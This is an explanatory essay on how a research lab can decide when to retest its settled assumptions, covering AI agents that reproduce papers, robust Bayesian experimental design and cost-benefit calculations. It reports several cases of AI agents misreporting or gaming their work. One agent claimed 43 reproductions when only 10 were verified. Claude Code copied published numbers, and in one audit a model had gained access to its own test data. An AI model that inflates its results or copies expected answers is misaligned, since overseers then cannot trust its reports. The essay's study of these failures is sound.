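Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, asked four AI agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. From each paper, they chose the experiment that needed the least computing but still supported the main claim. A run cost $12.21 on average. The agents confirmed 73 results in 400 attempts, so each confirmation cost about $66 including the failures. The best agent reproduced 41% of results when the papers' authors had released their code, data and trained models. When no code was available, the best rate was 15%. The researchers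 left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so these rates probably understate what the leading agents can do.

At these success rates, a failed attempt to reproduce a claim is weak evidence against it. Suppose an agent reproduces 41% of true results and never reproduces a false one. If a claim has a 1% chance of being false, a failed attempt raises that chance only to 1.7%. A success is much more informative, so cheap agents are better at confirming true assumptions than at exposing false ones.

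The lab also can't rely on an agent's own report. Salunkhe and colleagues used a separate model to check the agents' logs and outputs. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, reported reproducing 43 results, but the checker confirmed only 10 of its runs.

Agents do better with well-prepared materials. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code the original data and code for 54 papers, and it completed 93.4% of 221 tasks correctly. Ten of those tasks were impossible because data were missing. Claude Code recognized all ten when it had only the data and code, but it got 63.3% right when it could also read the paper, because it tended to copy the published number.

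An agent that tests a settled assumption should therefore not know which result everyone expects. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that received a study's data and a description of its methods, but not its paper, code or results. The three best agents still matched the direction of 85–91% of the published effects.

If a lab plans to repeat a test, it can prepare the files once and reuse them. *ReproBridge* (2026) spent $139.61 per paper on such files. The savings it measured would cover that cost after 8 to 13 rounds of reuse, which would take too long for an assumption that the lab retests only every few years.

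Most of these studies test reproduction, which means getting the same result from the same data. Kohler and colleagues distinguish this from replication, which uses new data. Rescoring the lab's old models would reproduce their benchmark scores exactly but wouldn't measure how useful the models are. The cheap agents therefore help much more with the number format, which can be tested entirely on a computer, than with the benchmark.

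### Allowing for a wrong model

The remedies so far assume that the lab has correctly described how a test's results relate to the truth. Statisticians have developed ways to choose experiments when that description may be wrong.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* treats choosing experiments as a game against an imaginary opponent called nature. The experimenter picks a method for choosing experiments, and nature then changes the process that produces the results so that the results reveal as little as possible. A budget limits how far nature can move this process from the experimenter's model. The experimenter picks the method that reveals the most in this worst case.

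The solution has a setting, α, between 0 and 1, that represents trust in the model. After a result, the experimenter updates by

posterior ∝ prior × (probability of the result under the hypothesis)^α

When α is 1, this is Bayes' rule. As α approaches 0, the experimenter stops learning from results, and the expected gain from every experiment falls to zero.

In the number-format example, an alarm is eight times as likely if the format does harm. With α at 0.5, the lab would treat it as only √8, or about 2.8, times as likely. One alarm would then raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2.8%, instead of 7.5%. The lab would need three alarms before it switched, rather than two.

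This protects the lab against misleading results, but it makes a settled assumption harder to overturn. It also can't restore a possibility to which the model gives zero probability, because the budget excludes any such possibility.

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace the probability of a result with a loss, a number that measures how badly a hypothesis fits it:

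posterior ∝ prior × exp(−ω × loss)

A larger ω gives the data more influence. Researchers can choose a loss that gives less weight to extreme results, and the method uses the same loss to select experiments. One simulation involved locating two hidden objects from signal strengths measured at different points. When some measurements were corrupted, the standard method explored badly and failed to locate both objects, while the new method located both. Overall, the new method did about as well as the standard method when the model was right and usually better when the model was wrong.

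Those tests covered corrupted measurements and wrong assumptions about noise. A false settled assumption is harder to handle because the result that exposes it may look like a corrupted measurement. If the loss gives little weight to results far from the forecast, the lab may discount that result. The lab also has to choose ω before it has any data, and few methods exist for doing that.

An older approach lets the influence of initial beliefs fade. Carl Hvarfner and colleagues proposed it in 2022 for Bayesian optimization, a way of finding good settings in few trials. Their method multiplies each option's usual score by

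belief^(β/n)

Here "belief" is how promising the user thinks the option is, n is the number of trials so far, and β controls how long the belief matters. Suppose β is 10 and the user considers one option 100 times less promising than another. The belief divides the less promising option's relative score by 100 at trial 10, but by only 1.6 at trial 100. Hvarfner and colleagues proved that a search using a common scoring rule can recover from a bad initial belief, and showed in experiments that good beliefs speed up the search.

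This would help the benchmark test only if its usual score were high. In Bayesian optimization, the model is normally uncertain about untried options, so they score well once the belief fades. A forecaster that is 98% sure of the benchmark has little such uncertainty. The fading also depends on how many trials the lab has run, even if none tested the benchmark. A better measure would be the time since anyone last tested the assumption directly.

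### A register, an auditor and a log

A lab could keep a register of its settled assumptions. Each entry would list the claim, what depends on it, its last direct test, the cheapest test that could change a decision, and a date for the next test. Labs already recalibrate scales and other instruments on a schedule.

The break-even point can set the retest date. Suppose the number format has just passed a perfect test, and each year there is about a 1% chance that a software update makes it harmful. Another test becomes worthwhile after nearly three years if one project is at stake, or after about six months if five are.

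The register fails if important assumptions are missing from it, and AI agents may be able to find some of those. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had agents list the defensible choices behind ten published studies and rerun the analyses with different ones. This took a few hours and tens of dollars per paper. The choices most able to overturn a conclusion were mostly ones the papers didn't discuss. Five of the ten papers claimed their findings were robust when their own data didn't support this. The agents were examining choices in data analysis, so the study doesn't show that they would notice an assumption shared by a whole field.

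A second model or a person should also look for errors independently. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) gave audit agents complete records of research by other AI agents. Scientists who worked with the audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. The agents also found that a model had gained access to its own test data, so the team returned to an earlier version and repeated the work.

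An audit like this catches mistakes that leave traces in the records, but it can miss a misleading benchmark because every record may still be accurate. The lab should ask the second model which assumption is most likely to be false before showing it the forecaster's answer. In a pilot by Gao and Xiao, 150 agents analysed the same data and often disagreed. Written reviews by other agents barely reduced the disagreement. It shrank sharply after the analysing agents saw the top-rated reports, largely because they copied them. Paying people bonuses for finding confident errors has worked with web pages, but paying for proposed experiments is untested.

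Finally, the lab should keep a log of its forecasts for the experiments it rejects. When a random draw later selects one of them, or another group publishes a similar result, the lab can compare the result with the forecast. The log takes almost no extra work because the forecasts already exist. It will fill slowly, though, and published results are a biased sample, so the lab should analyse them separately from the random tests. Both the log and the register are proposals, but Kanke's trial, in which every proposed experiment was attempted, shows that forecasts for low-ranked experiments can be informative once results exist.

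### One procedure

The best-supported parts are the random sample, the value-of-information calculation, the scoring of a whole series of runs, and independent checks by agents that don't know the expected answer. A lab could combine them as follows:

1. List the settled assumptions in a register, with the work that depends on each one and the cheapest series of tests that could change a decision.
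2. Draw the random share from this list, and use the results to estimate how often assumptions of each kind are false.
3. Score every other test on the list with that estimate instead of the forecaster's probability. Count the losses to all dependants, and allow for the point at which the lab would change course without a test.
4. Divide the value of each test by its cost, and rank it alongside the proposed improvements, valued in the same units.
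5. Hide the expected result from whoever runs the test, and have a different model or person check the records. Confirm a surprising result with a different method if a second result could change the decision.
6. Record the result, update the estimate and set the next test date.

This ranking leaves out confidence caps and the citation formula because the lab has better ways to estimate the same things. It also leaves out the robust design methods, which may help plan a test but could make a neglected assumption harder to overturn.

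Suppose a lab expects to lose $200,000 over the next year if it keeps choosing models with a misleading benchmark, and replacing the benchmark would cost $20,000. Discovering that the benchmark is misleading would then save $180,000. Hiring engineers to test it in a separate study would cost $5,000. If the lab uses the forecaster's 2% chance that the benchmark is misleading, a reliable test is worth $3,600, so the lab would reject the study. If random tests show that about 5% of similar assumptions are false, the test is worth $9,000 and the lab should pay for it.

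If the lab can get an equally reliable answer for $1,000 by using engineers who already work with its models, the test is worth running even at 2%. At 5%, it returns $9 per dollar spent and would rank above any improvement that returns less. The $200,000 loss is only a guess, but at this price the test would be worthwhile even if the true loss were as low as $40,000.
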